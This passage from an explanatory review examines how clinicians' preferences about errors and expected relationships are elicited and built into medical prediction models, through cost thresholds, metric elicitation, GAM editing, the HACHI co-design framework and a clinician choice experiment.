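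C and D could be the same model with two different thresholds, since lowering the threshold finds some cases that would otherwise be missed but adds false alarms. Developers can therefore sometimes meet a clinician's preference about errors by changing the threshold instead of building a new model.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a patient has probability $p$ of having the disease, a missed case costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{\text{alarm}}$. If the doctor does nothing, the expected cost is $p \cdot c_{\text{miss}}$. If she acts, it is $(1-p) \cdot c_{\text{alarm}}$. Acting is better, or at least no worse, when

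$$p \cdot c_{\text{miss}} \ge (1-p) \cdot c_{\text{alarm}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a missed case has a harm of 9 and a false alarm a harm of 1, the threshold for acting is a risk of 10%. For a patient with a risk of 8%, the expected harm is 0.72 from doing nothing and 0.92 from acting, so the doctor should wait. At 12%, the expected harms are 1.08 and 0.88, so she should act. The surgeons' 10% threshold for ovarian tumours implies the same trade-off.

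The formula works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. If patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a risk of 5%, the doctor will act on some patients she would rather leave alone. The right ratio also varies with the setting, and Wynants and colleagues argue that there is usually no single best threshold for a model.

### Finding the ratio by comparisons

Few doctors could say offhand whether a missed cancer is six or sixteen times as bad as a false alarm, but they may be able to choose between models C and D. D misses 15 fewer cancers than C but raises 110 more false alarms, so a doctor who prefers D must think a missed cancer is at least 110/15, or about 7.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Further choices between models would narrow the range.

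Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned this idea into a procedure called metric elicitation. They assume that the doctor scores a model with a linear metric,

$$\text{score} = m_{11} \cdot TP + m_{00} \cdot TN,$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the shares of patients who are true positives and true negatives. Because the number of people with the disease is fixed, each extra true positive is one missed case fewer, so $m_{11}$ is also the cost of a missed case. In the same way, $m_{00}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Only the ratio of the weights affects which model scores higher, so the researchers represent both weights by a single angle $\theta$, with $m_{11} = \cos\theta$ and $m_{00} = \sin\theta$. At 0° only missed cases matter, at 90° only false alarms matter, and at 45° they matter equally.

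Each angle has its own best threshold and therefore its own confusion matrix. As the angle increases from 0° to 90°, the doctor's score for these matrices rises to a single peak and then falls. The procedure searches for that peak by dividing the range into four equal parts, asking the doctor to compare each of the four neighbouring pairs of matrices, and keeping the half of the range that contains the peak.

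The next table shows the first four queries for a doctor whose true ratio is 9 to 1. The procedure isn't given this ratio. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses 1,000 patients whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so a threshold of $t$ produces $500t^2$ missed cases and $500(1-t)^2$ false alarms.

| Option | Angle | Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Cost to this doctor |
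|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0° | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Q | 22.5° | 0.29 | 43 | 250 | 636 |
| R | 45° | 0.50 | 125 | 125 | 1,250 |
| S | 67.5° | 0.71 | 250 | 43 | 2,293 |
| T | 90° | 1 | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |

The doctor prefers P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S to T. The peak must therefore be near P, so the procedure keeps the range from 0° to 45° and divides it again. The next two rounds narrow the range to 0–22.5° and then 0–11.25°, and the fourth narrows it to 2.8–8.4°. These sixteen queries show that the doctor considers a missed case between 7 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

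Each further round halves the range, so the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the precision, as $O(\log 1/\epsilon)$ for a final range of width $\epsilon$. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. In simulations with artificial doctors, they recovered the weights almost exactly with a final range of 0.02 radians (about 1°), which takes seven rounds.

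The guarantee requires the doctor's score to be linear, to rise with both kinds of correct answer and to depend only on the confusion matrix. The score isn't linear if, for example, a clinic can perform only 50 biopsies a week, because the 51st false alarm is worse than the 50th. The patients' risks must also be spread out without gaps or clusters at a single value, and the developer must be able to estimate them well.

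Real doctors also make mistakes, particularly when two options are almost equally good. The researchers allow for this by assuming that an answer may be wrong whenever the two scores differ by less than some amount $\epsilon_\Omega$. The error in each weight is then at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon + \frac{2}{k_0}\sqrt{2 k_1 \epsilon_\Omega},$$

where $k_0$ and $k_1$ describe how densely patients' risks cluster around the best threshold (both are 1 in the example). More queries shrink the first term but not the second. Suppose the doctor can go wrong when two options differ by the equivalent of about one missed case in 1,000 patients. The second term is then about 0.09, while her true weight for false alarms is only 0.11. In the worst case, the procedure could return any ratio from about 5 to almost 50.

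This could easily happen in the example. In the fourth round, the doctor compares 4 missed cases and 414 false alarms with 8 missed cases and 379 false alarms. By her weights, the two options differ by the equivalent of less than half a missed case.

A confusion matrix also doesn't show how a model uses its inputs, and the researchers exclude metrics that depend on a model's interpretability. If doctors treated every man with a predicted survival below 58%, models A and B from the earlier examples would both flag only the fifth man in the test set. Their confusion matrices would be identical, so an oncologist comparing the matrices could not object to how model B responds to cancer stage. Metric elicitation therefore complements the surveys of expected relationships but can't replace them.

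### A trial with ten people

Hiranandani tested the procedure on people in his doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications*. Ten participants saw pairs of imaginary computer systems for diagnosing cancer, with flow charts and bar charts of each system's results for 100 patients, and chose the one they would want their doctor to use. The search took about five rounds, each with at most three questions because one of the original four turned out to be unnecessary. Each participant then answered fifteen check questions about randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that the search was over.

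The procedure estimated that six participants considered a missed cancer six or seven times as bad as a false alarm, two considered it about twice as bad, and the other two about 31 times as bad. These ratios imply thresholds from 3% to 36%. The highest ratios are the least certain, because raising or lowering the weight on false alarms by 0.015, which is within the search's tolerance, would change a ratio of 31 to about 21 or 62.

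The recovered weights predicted between 11 and 15 of each participant's fifteen check answers, or 91% overall. Hiranandani acknowledges in the thesis that this is hard to interpret without a baseline, but one can estimate a rough baseline from how the questions were made. Hiranandani drew both options from a circle in which true positives and true negatives varied equally. In about half of such pairs, one option makes fewer errors of both kinds, so any sensible weights favour it. If a participant's true weights are in a ratio of 7 to 1, a rule that weighs both errors equally would still predict about 80% of the answers. The recovered weights improved on that by less than two questions in fifteen.

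The participants were 25 to 28 years old, and four were still in graduate school. Five reported no knowledge of healthcare, two reported some, and three didn't answer. The study can show that educated people can complete the task and answer fairly consistently, but not what weights clinicians hold or whether they would answer more consistently. Clinicians know more about the consequences, but that could also make the questions harder for them. Even these participants wanted to know the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment and the cost of a false alarm, and a clinician might refuse to choose without such details.

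The interviews support asking clinicians to make comparisons rather than questioning them directly. All ten participants said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two charts was easier.

### Physicians who want a cautious model

In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure*, Sax, Sturmer and colleagues (2022) studied physicians' views of a model the researchers planned to introduce in emergency departments. The model predicts whether a patient with acute heart failure will have a severe adverse event within 30 days, which helps doctors decide whom to admit. The researchers interviewed eight emergency physicians in northern California and surveyed 67 of the 103 who worked at three hospitals.

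The paper reports that physicians would be more comfortable with a model that was biased towards caution. It supports this with two quoted interview remarks and gives no survey percentage. One of these physicians did not mind if the model was a black box, and would have only mild hesitation given some education and a model that leaned towards cautious practice. For this physician, a preference about errors partly replaced the wish to understand the model's behaviour.

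A developer could satisfy the request by either doubling every predicted risk or halving the threshold. Both would lead to the same admissions (as long as no doubled risk exceeds 100%), but doubling the risks would make the displayed numbers false. The interviewed physicians wanted to see the exact risk and discuss it with patients, so halving the threshold is the better choice.

Caution also conflicts with the model's purpose. American emergency departments already admit about 80% of patients with acute heart failure, and Sax and colleagues want to identify those who could safely go home. The physicians also had personal reasons for caution. Several hoped a shared risk threshold would protect them legally, and one described the danger of being an outlier among colleagues. If a physician counts a missed case as a risk to her career as well as to the patient, the weights elicited from her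 will reflect both risks.

### Thresholds inferred from prescriptions

Developers can look at which patients clinicians treat instead of asking clinicians for their preferences. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) did this for statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*. They studied 4,705 patients without a history of heart disease or diabetes whom doctors at Stanford had screened between 2009 and 2013. They used equations published in 2013 to calculate each patient's ten-year risk of major cardiovascular disease, and recorded whether a doctor had prescribed a statin within 180 days. Doctors had done so for 22.2% of the patients.

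The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of treatment at each level of risk:

$$P(\text{statin}) = \text{logistic}\bigl(b_1 \log(\text{risk}) + b_2\bigr)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A version without the logarithm fitted slightly less well. Each curve gives two thresholds: the risk at which doctors treat half of patients, and the risk at which they treat the same share of patients as in the whole group.

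| Curve and period | Risk at which doctors treat half | Risk at which doctors treat the overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 2009–2013 | 23.0% | 3.6% |
| Linear, 2009–2013 | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Logarithmic, after 2013 | 23.7% | 3.9% |

By the threshold formula, a threshold of 23.0% means that failing to treat someone who will develop the disease is about 3 times as bad as treating someone who won't, while a threshold of 3.6% means it is 27 times as bad. Patel and colleagues say that only the 23.0% threshold has a basis in decision theory, because it marks where doctors as a group are undecided. They also note that both thresholds are close to cut-offs in treatment guidelines, but the guidelines have three (5%, 7.5% and 20%), so some agreement was likely.

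The share of patients the doctors treated seems to rise gradually with risk rather than jump at a threshold. The curve calculated from the published figures implies that they treated about 26% of patients with a 5% risk and 36% of those with a 10% risk. Such a gentle slope could mean that doctors disagree with one another, that patients differ in their willingness to take a statin, or that doctors judge risk differently from the equations. The doctors in the first group couldn't have used the equations, which didn't exist yet.

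If doctors consistently judged risk to be higher or lower than the equations' estimates, the method would misestimate their treatment threshold. For example, if every doctor treated patients at a 10% risk but judged the risk to be half of what the equations give, the method would report a threshold of 20%. The researchers checked that the equations ranked patients about as well at Stanford as elsewhere, but they report no calibration check.

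Patel and colleagues recommend using the inferred threshold as a reference point for a new model and to monitor practice. They warn against adopting it uncritically, because past decisions may reflect outdated knowledge or unequal treatment of some groups, and a model that uses the threshold would make those habits permanent.

### When physicians' answers and prescriptions disagree

Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared stated and inferred thresholds in the Cleveland Clinic hospital system. Venous thromboembolism is a blood clot in a vein, which can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Hospitals can prevent some clots with heparin, but the drug also causes bleeding. Guidelines recommend it only for patients at high risk but don't define high risk.

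The researchers asked 214 physicians what probability of a clot they would call high risk. The median answer was 5%. They also asked how many patients the physicians would be willing to treat to prevent one clot, and the median was 50. Heparin prevents about 46% of clots, so by the researchers' formula this answer implies a threshold of

$$\frac{1}{50 \times 0.46} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The paper gives 5.4% and doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are close to the direct answer.

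The physicians' prescriptions suggested a much lower threshold. Using records of 47,889 patients from 2017 to 2020, the researchers estimated that doctors gave heparin to half of the patients whose predicted risk was 1.25%. By the cost formula, a threshold of 5%, the median survey answer, implies that an untreated clot is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while a threshold of 1.25% implies that it is 79 times as bad. A separate cost-effectiveness analysis put the threshold at 1%.

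The 1.25% figure is doubtful. About 74% of patients were below it, and if treatment becomes more common as risk rises, doctors gave heparin to fewer than half of them. Even if every patient above it received the drug, the overall rate could be at most 0.74 × 50% + 26% = 63%. The actual rate was 61%, so close to this maximum that a smooth curve could hardly produce it. If the risk at which doctors treat half of patients is in fact lower than 1.25%, the gap between what physicians say and what they do is even wider.

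*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) cites similar evidence that physicians' intuitive estimates of their thresholds don't match the thresholds at which they treat, and that physicians often predict patients' risk inaccurately.

The survey answers may be misleading. A physician might give heparin to patients she would call medium-risk, so the threshold for "high risk" may not be the threshold for treatment. The answer scale ran from 0% to 10%, and the median answer was exactly in the middle, where people with no firm view might settle. However, the question about the number of patients had no scale and led to a similar threshold. Physicians may also not realise how rare clots are. Half of the patients eligible for heparin had a predicted risk of 0.7% or less, and a threshold of 5.4% would class fewer than 4% of patients as high-risk.

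But the prescriptions may not show what physicians value either. Hospital quality measures have encouraged the use of heparin for decades. According to *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism? Comparing Approaches to Determining an Appropriate Threshold*, apparently an earlier version of the study, the hospitals required doctors to use a risk calculator at the time, although some declined its advice. A threshold inferred from those prescriptions partly reflects the calculator, so using it to set the calculator's threshold would be circular. Overrides of a system's recommendations raise a similar problem.

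Mittman and colleagues estimate that 17.4 of every 1,000 patients would have a clot or a major bleed with the threshold from the survey, compared with 16.0 with the one from prescriptions. Counting the two outcomes together treats them as equally harmful, which is another value judgement that some physicians might dispute.

Researchers could learn more by showing physicians the consequences of their answers. A physician who chose 5% would see how few patients would receive heparin and how many clots and bleeds to expect, and could then change her answer. If she lowered it to about 1%, she was probably unfamiliar with the numbers when she first answered. If she kept it at 5%, hospital policy or habit would more likely explain what she prescribes.

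## Case reports: clinicians editing and co-designing models

In the survey studies, clinicians gave their judgements and researchers then changed the model. Clinicians can also work on the model directly, by redrawing part of a finished model or by reviewing each draft while an AI system builds one. The evidence on both approaches comes from case reports, in which a team describes what it changed and why.

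### Models built from separate curves

To redraw part of a model, a clinician needs one whose parts she can change separately. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, and the left-hand side is its log odds, a scale on which 0 means 50%. The starting value $\beta_0$ is the same for everyone. Each curve $f_j$ turns a patient's value for one feature into an amount that raises or lowers the total. The curves can take any shape, which makes GAMs more accurate than simple linear models, according to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). GAMs can also match the accuracy of models that are much harder to read. On the pneumonia project's data, *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC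 of 0.853 for a GAM, 0.850 for XGBoost and 0.845 for a random forest.

The table shows how two edits would affect an invented patient, a 102-year-old with asthma and pneumonia.

| | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age 102 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Asthma | −0.3 | 0 |
| All other features | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total (log odds) | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Predicted risk of death | 17% | 27% |

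The software stores each curve as a list of numbers, one for each range of the feature's values. An edit replaces some of these numbers and leaves the other curves alone, so nobody has to retrain the model.

Retraining could even undo the correction. If a developer deleted asthma from the records and trained a new model, that model could still give asthmatic patients a low risk through related features, such as chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma curve avoids this because the other curves stay the same. However, many GAMs include a few terms that depend on two features, and the clinical models described below had ten each. If one of those terms involved asthma, flattening the asthma curve would remove only part of the effect.

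### Editing the pneumonia model

GAM Changer is a program for making such edits. Wang and colleagues describe it in *Interpretability, Then What?*, the 2022 paper that also discusses the sepsis temperature curve. The program displays one curve at a time, and the user can select a stretch of it to flatten, replace with a straight line, make monotonic or set to zero.

The researchers tried it on a GAM trained with data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. A machine-learning researcher shared his or her screen with a physician and two other researchers on a video call, and made each edit after discussing it with them. The paper reports three edits:

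| Part of the model | Original pattern | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 100 | Risk falls to the level of patients about 30 years younger | Give these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones | Without strong evidence that their risk is lower, they could lose care they need |
| Age 81 to 87 | Risk jumps by 4.89% between 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients aged 81 to 86 could miss care |
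| Asthma | Asthma lowers the risk | Remove the effect | Asthmatic patients could miss care if the model guided admissions |

Wang and colleagues report the effect on accuracy only for the first edit, which lowered it by 0.0004 in a sample of 5,000 patients. The edit affected 28 of them, and the edited model wrongly classified two more survivors as likely to die, which accounts for the drop. This is weak evidence about whether the edit was right, because the sample came from the training data and contained very few people over 100. The researchers also note that small changes to one curve hardly affect overall scores. They don't report the edited model's AUC.

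All three edits raise the predicted risk for the patients concerned, and the stated reasons are about the harm of underestimating that risk. Those reasons don't depend on knowing what caused the patterns. The team smoothed the jump at 86, for example, without finding out its cause.

Wang and colleagues call the asthma edit conservative because asthmatic patients should arguably have a higher risk than average. They say further experiments are needed to show whether it needs more adjustment. They also mention no edits for chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, both of which lowered the predicted risk in Caruana and colleagues' study of the same data. Patients with these conditions may have needed the same protection.

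GAM Changer has several safeguards against careless edits. One panel recalculates accuracy, the AUC and the confusion matrix after each change, for all patients, for those in the selected range or for a group such as women. Another compares the affected patients with everyone else and lists the features on which they differ most. In the pneumonia case, it showed that the patients over 100 were disproportionately women. A third panel keeps a dated record of every edit, with space for the user's reasons. Users can undo an edit or return to an earlier version, and they must confirm every edit before saving the model.

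### Editing the sepsis model

In the sepsis case, the physician made the edits while three researchers watched. The model used data from 26,564 children and had an AUC of 0.865 before the edits. Besides smoothing the temperature curve, the physician changed the curves for breathing rate and blood pressure, both measured as differences from the normal value for the child's age.

Sepsis becomes more likely when a child breathes much faster or much slower than normal, so the curve for breathing rate is roughly U-shaped and a monotonic constraint on the whole feature would not fit it. GAM Changer can make just one side of the curve monotonic using isotonic regression, which changes the curve as little as possible. Suppose 30 children in one range have a contribution of 0.30 and 10 children in the next have 0.20. Isotonic regression removes this drop by giving both ranges their weighted average,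 0.275.

The physician used this method for children who breathed 7 to 40 more times per minute than normal. A straight line would also have removed the dips, but it would have lost a flat stretch between 8 and 28 extra breaths per minute. The physician kept that stretch because children with asthma or bronchiolitis (a common lung infection) often breathe at these rates and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

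The blood pressure edits also reflected a value judgement. Very low readings are often measurement errors, and only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had a reading more than 20 points below normal. The physician still raised the predicted risk for this group, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the physician kept a sudden rise in predicted risk at very high readings, although these readings were probably errors too. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because they consider false positives much riskier there.

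The physician said that removing unpredictable behaviour made the model "deeply safer" and warned that a child could die because a dip in the curve had kept the model from raising an alarm. But the paper gives no performance figures for the edited sepsis model, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the added caution would cause.

### Building a model from clinical notes

Clinicians can intervene earlier, while a model's features are still undecided. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, present a framework for this called HACHI, developed mainly at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). It uses an AI agent, here a language model that can also run statistical software, to find predictors in doctors' and nurses' notes. Each predictor is a yes-no question, such as whether a child lost consciousness. A round has four steps:

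1. The agent reads the notes and lists key phrases for each patient.
2. It finds phrases that help to predict the outcome and turns them into candidate questions.
3. It answers each question for every patient from the notes. If a new question improves the model's AUC on validation patients, it replaces an old one.
4. Clinicians and data scientists review the questions, the answers and the patients for whom the model was wrong. They then change the agent's instructions, the data or the selection rule for the next round.

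The finished model is a logistic regression in which each "yes" adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so it is a very simple GAM. A doctor could use it without the language model by answering the questions herself.

The first task was to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury. Doctors want to give these children a CT scan but spare the others the radiation. The team was one paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They began with data on 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who didn't, from two hospital campuses, and limited the model to five questions.

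| Round | AUC | Problem the team found | Change for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Some questions picked up scan results or staff's writing habits | Remove children with known results and ask only about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accept only questions that affect risk in the expected direction |
| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at the Oakland campus but 0.71 at Mission Bay | Give both campuses equal weight |
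| 4 | 0.91 | | |

In the first round, the agent had chosen a question about whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn of a bleed from the CT scan, the test the model is supposed to help them decide on. The team found that half of these patients had arrived from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results. Other children's notes contained results even though the team had kept only notes dated before the scan. This error, in which the data contain the answer, is called data leakage. After the team removed the affected children, the first model's AUC fell to 0.88, so a developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the faulty version.

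The final model uses loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. Loss of consciousness has the largest effect and multiplies the odds of a brain injury by about 4.9. The model's AUC at Mission Bay was 0.86. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had reported 0.80 in a preprint with the same title.

The researchers compared the model with PECARN, a widely used rule for deciding which children to scan, and with a model based on a single list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature. They set the thresholds so that each model would catch about 90% of the brain injuries.

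| | AUC | Injured children caught | Uninjured children cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN | 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| OpenEvidence list | 0.85 | 91% | 64% |
| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 91% | 81% |

The estimates in the last column are uncertain. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 88% for HACHI's 81%, and from 0% to 88% for the OpenEvidence model. The chosen threshold also favours HACHI's strengths. PECARN's designers wanted to miss as few injuries as possible, whereas the HACHI model would miss about nine in every hundred at this threshold, which many emergency doctors might consider too many.

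For the second task, an anaesthetist, an analyst and two data scientists built a ten-question model of acute kidney injury after general surgery. They used anaesthetists' preoperative notes on 800 patients who developed the condition and 800 who didn't. The first model had an AUC of only 0.60. The team noticed that the default instructions limited the agent to the patient's characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. The AUC rose to 0.70 when they included surgical factors. The team then worried that two doctors might answer vague questions differently for the same patient, so they told the agent to add concrete examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 ml for major surgery. The third model reached an AUC of 0.73.

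On patients from a later period, the models from the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, while an established model and the OpenEvidence list both scored 0.67. These scores are better evidence than the brain injury scores, because the team had looked at the brain injury data between rounds. The gain may be modest in practice, though. When the final model caught 92% of the kidney injuries in the earlier period, it cleared only 31% of the patients without one. The OpenEvidence model cleared 27% while catching nearly the same share of injuries.

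### How much the clinicians contributed

Feng and colleagues conclude that human oversight was essential. Some of the corrections did depend on medical knowledge, such as recognising that a brain bleed is a scan result or that a normal coma score should be reassuring. But any analyst could have compared the two campuses, and the data scientists suggested the rule about the direction of each question's effect. That rule relied on the language model to supply the expected directions, so the clinicians' objection led to a check that they didn't perform themselves. In the kidney study, the largest improvement came from correcting the team's own instructions.

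To measure the clinicians' contribution, the researchers would need to compare the model with one that a team of data scientists had revised alone for the same number of rounds. In the preprint, letting the agent search for longer didn't significantly improve the AUC, so extra computing time probably doesn't explain the gains. In *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues, who include members of the HACHI team, say the benefit of expert involvement remains difficult to measure. They also suggest that the team might have caught the leakage earlier if everyone could have seen when each note was written.

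The cases show that the work is feasible. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), each team needed less than eight hours of feedback. The cases can't show whether other clinicians would make the same changes, because each HACHI team had only one practising doctor and each GAM Changer session had only one physician. These doctors also co-authored the papers. Feng and colleagues say future work should examine whether different teams reach similar results.

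A user study of GAM Changer suggests that people editing the same model might not make the same changes. Wang and colleagues recruited seven data scientists who already used GAMs, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media. In sessions of about an hour, they edited a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. They rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 on average for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. But they disagreed about a curve that gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with slightly more. Five participants thought this made sense, perhaps because people without debt have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one to make it monotonic and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another left it alone, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first.

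No clinicians took part, and the disagreement was about lending. Researchers could run the same test in medicine by giving several doctors identical copies of a model, letting each doctor edit their copy separately, and measuring the SHAP distances between the edited models.

The papers also don't show whether patients benefit. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance, and UCSF says its researchers plan to test HACHI models in clinical settings. To learn whether the edits helped, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used the edited model with patients whose doctors used the original, because monitoring alone wouldn't show this.

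### The dispute over direct editing

One participant in the user study worried that anyone with access to a model could add whatever relationship they wanted instead of letting it learn from the data. In the sepsis model, for example, some features record whether words such as "pain" appear in the description of a child's complaint. A doctor who believed that certain families exaggerate pain could lower the risk attached to that word, and her prejudice would then affect the predictions for every child whose description includes it.

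Wang and colleagues reply that their tool makes edits visible and reversible. The same participant liked the edit history and thought it could help with the documentation that auditors review. The tool may also be more open than existing practice, since most of the participants already corrected strange patterns by other means, such as removing features. One trained several models and chose those that were accurate and followed the expected trends, and considered retraining more "objective" than editing. But choosing a model this way involves the same judgement about which trends are right, and it may leave no record of the models the developer rejected.

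The reply is a convincing case for editing over hidden adjustments, but a visible edit helps only if someone competent reviews it. The reviewer can't tell a good edit from a bad one by the tool's accuracy figures, because removing the asthma effect and making an edit based on prejudice should both slightly lower accuracy on the hospital records. The reviewer has to judge the stated reason for the edit, preferably with evidence from outside the data. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't guarantee protection against harmful bias or deliberate manipulation, and they call for guidelines on editing and research into how to audit it.

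HACHI gives clinicians less freedom, because a question they suggest enters the model only if it improves the AUC. This requirement makes it harder to add a prejudice that the data contradict, but it would also block a justified correction, such as a higher predicted risk for asthmatic patients. The rule about the direction of effects could exclude a question that made asthma look protective, but it couldn't add asthma as a risk factor.

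## Controlled experiments: do clinicians recognise and use the aligned model?

In the case reports, clinicians knew which part of a model they were changing and could ask its developers about it. Feedback-driven alignment, the loop borrowed from language models, is harder for clinicians because they see what two models produce for the same patient and have to pick the better one without knowing how the models differ. Vallon and colleagues tested whether clinicians can do this, using the constrained and unconstrained versions of their prostate cancer model. The researchers knew which version followed the nine relationships that clinicians expect, so they could check how often the clinicians chose it.

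### Choosing between two charts

Six clinicians with expertise in prostate cancer each judged 36 patients, giving 216 choices in all, and no patient was judged by more than one clinician. For every patient, the clinician saw two bar charts of SHAP values side by side, one for each model. Each chart listed the five features most important in that model, the patient's values for them, and how far each one raised or lowered the predicted chance of survival. The clinician picked the chart that seemed to show the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers randomised which model's chart appeared on the left.

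Before starting, the clinicians watched a ten-minute video about the task and took a ten-question test on the data and the charts. Anyone who got a question wrong received an explanation. The clinicians knew the study was about aligning prediction models with clinical experience, but not how the two models differed.

The researchers deliberately chose pairs of models that differed a lot. They trained both versions on 150 random samples of 400 men each, a sample size at which the two were about equally accurate on average but behaved differently. They drew nine pairs at random from the quarter of pairs with the largest SHAP distances. For each pair, they selected 24 men from the test set, half at random and half from the quarter with the largest totals of absolute SHAP values. (The paper doesn't make clear whether these totals describe one model or the difference between the two.) Each clinician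 judged four men from every pair.

This selection should have made the task easier than it would be in practice. A developer with the whole registry would train on tens of thousands of men, and the two versions would then behave more alike.

### An even split and a rising slope

The clinicians chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients, or 47.7% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). Guessing would give 50%. Their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose the constrained model and 2.65 when they chose the other one, so they were no more confident when they were right. Both averages are below the middle of the scale.

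These figures are in the paper's appendix. The main text reports a logistic regression that relates each choice to the SHAP distance between the two models for that patient:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_{\text{pair}} + 0.2947 \times \text{SHAP distance}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the clinician picks the constrained model, and $a_{\text{pair}}$ is a separate intercept for each of the nine pairs of models. The slope (standard error 0.137, p = 0.031) corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^{0.2947} \approx 1.34$, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.03 to 1.76. A clinician with a 50% chance of choosing the constrained model at one distance would have a 57% chance at a distance one unit larger.

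The average distance for these patients was about 5.1, far above the 0.20 between the invented models A and B. This is probably because software for boosted trees usually gives SHAP values in log odds rather than probabilities.

Vallon and colleagues interpret the slope to mean that the more the two models differ for a patient, the more easily a clinician can see the difference and pick the constrained one. They call this first evidence that clinical prediction models can meet a key requirement of feedback-driven alignment.

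The even split is hard to reconcile with the explanation that small differences were merely hard to see. If that were the reason, clinicians would have guessed when the charts were similar and chosen the constrained model more often as the charts diverged. Its share would have started at 50% and risen, so the average would have been above 50%. Because the average was 47.7% and the slope was rising, clinicians must have preferred the unconstrained model where the distances were small.

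The table shows how the two accounts differ. Both columns use the published slope and leave out differences between pairs. In one, the share is 47.7% at the average distance, as observed, and in the other it is 50% at a distance of zero, as the visibility account requires.

| SHAP distance | Constrained model chosen, fitted to the observed average | Constrained model chosen, if small differences were only hard to see |
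|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 64% |
| 5.1 | 48% | 82% |
| 8 | 68% | 91% |

The figures fitted to the observed average can't be right at the smallest distances, because at a distance of zero the charts would be identical and nobody could prefer one of them. But the visibility figures fit the data much worse, because they imply that clinicians would have chosen the constrained model for around four in five patients at the average distance.

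A weaker form of the visibility account is still possible. If clinicians guessed when distances were small and chose the constrained model 58% of the time when distances were large, the average could be 54%, which is just inside the confidence interval. The slope would then have to be much shallower than the published one.

Each pair of models has its own starting value, so the slope comes only from comparing patients whom clinicians judged with the same two models. The standard deviation of SHAP distances was roughly 4 across all patients but only about 1 within a pair, as estimated from the published confidence intervals for the average distances and the standard error of the slope. A realistic comparison is therefore between a patient one unit below the pair's average distance and a patient one unit above it. In a typical pair, the slope would put the constrained model's share at about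 40% for one and 55% for the other.

Across all the patients, the relationship nearly disappears. The average distance was 5.42 where clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 where they chose the other. The gap of 0.54 is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A slope of 0.29 across the whole group would have produced a gap of several units. Clinicians apparently weren't much better at picking the constrained model in the pairs that differed most, although the visibility account predicts that they would be.

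### Why a clinician might reject the constrained model

The clinicians may have judged well and still split evenly, because the constraints covered nine of the model's 23 features. Both versions learned the effects of the other 14 without constraints, from only 400 men. Two of those 14, external radiotherapy and whether the tumour had reached the tip of the prostate, appear in the researchers' test questions about a sample chart. A clinician who saw an absurd bar for radiotherapy in the constrained model's chart could reasonably have chosen the other model.

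The slope may also have a cause unrelated to the clinicians' expectations about stage or PSA. Men with unusual values tend to have longer bars, and the two models can differ more when bars are longer. An unconstrained model that has learned chance patterns might give some of these men implausibly long bars. Clinicians who distrusted any very long bar would then choose the constrained model more often at larger distances, even if they never noticed a relationship in the wrong direction.

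Researchers could separate these explanations by asking clinicians which bar they had based their choice on. They could also check whether confidence rose with distance, as it should have if larger differences were easier to see, but the paper reports only the two averages.

### Six clinicians and one rating per patient

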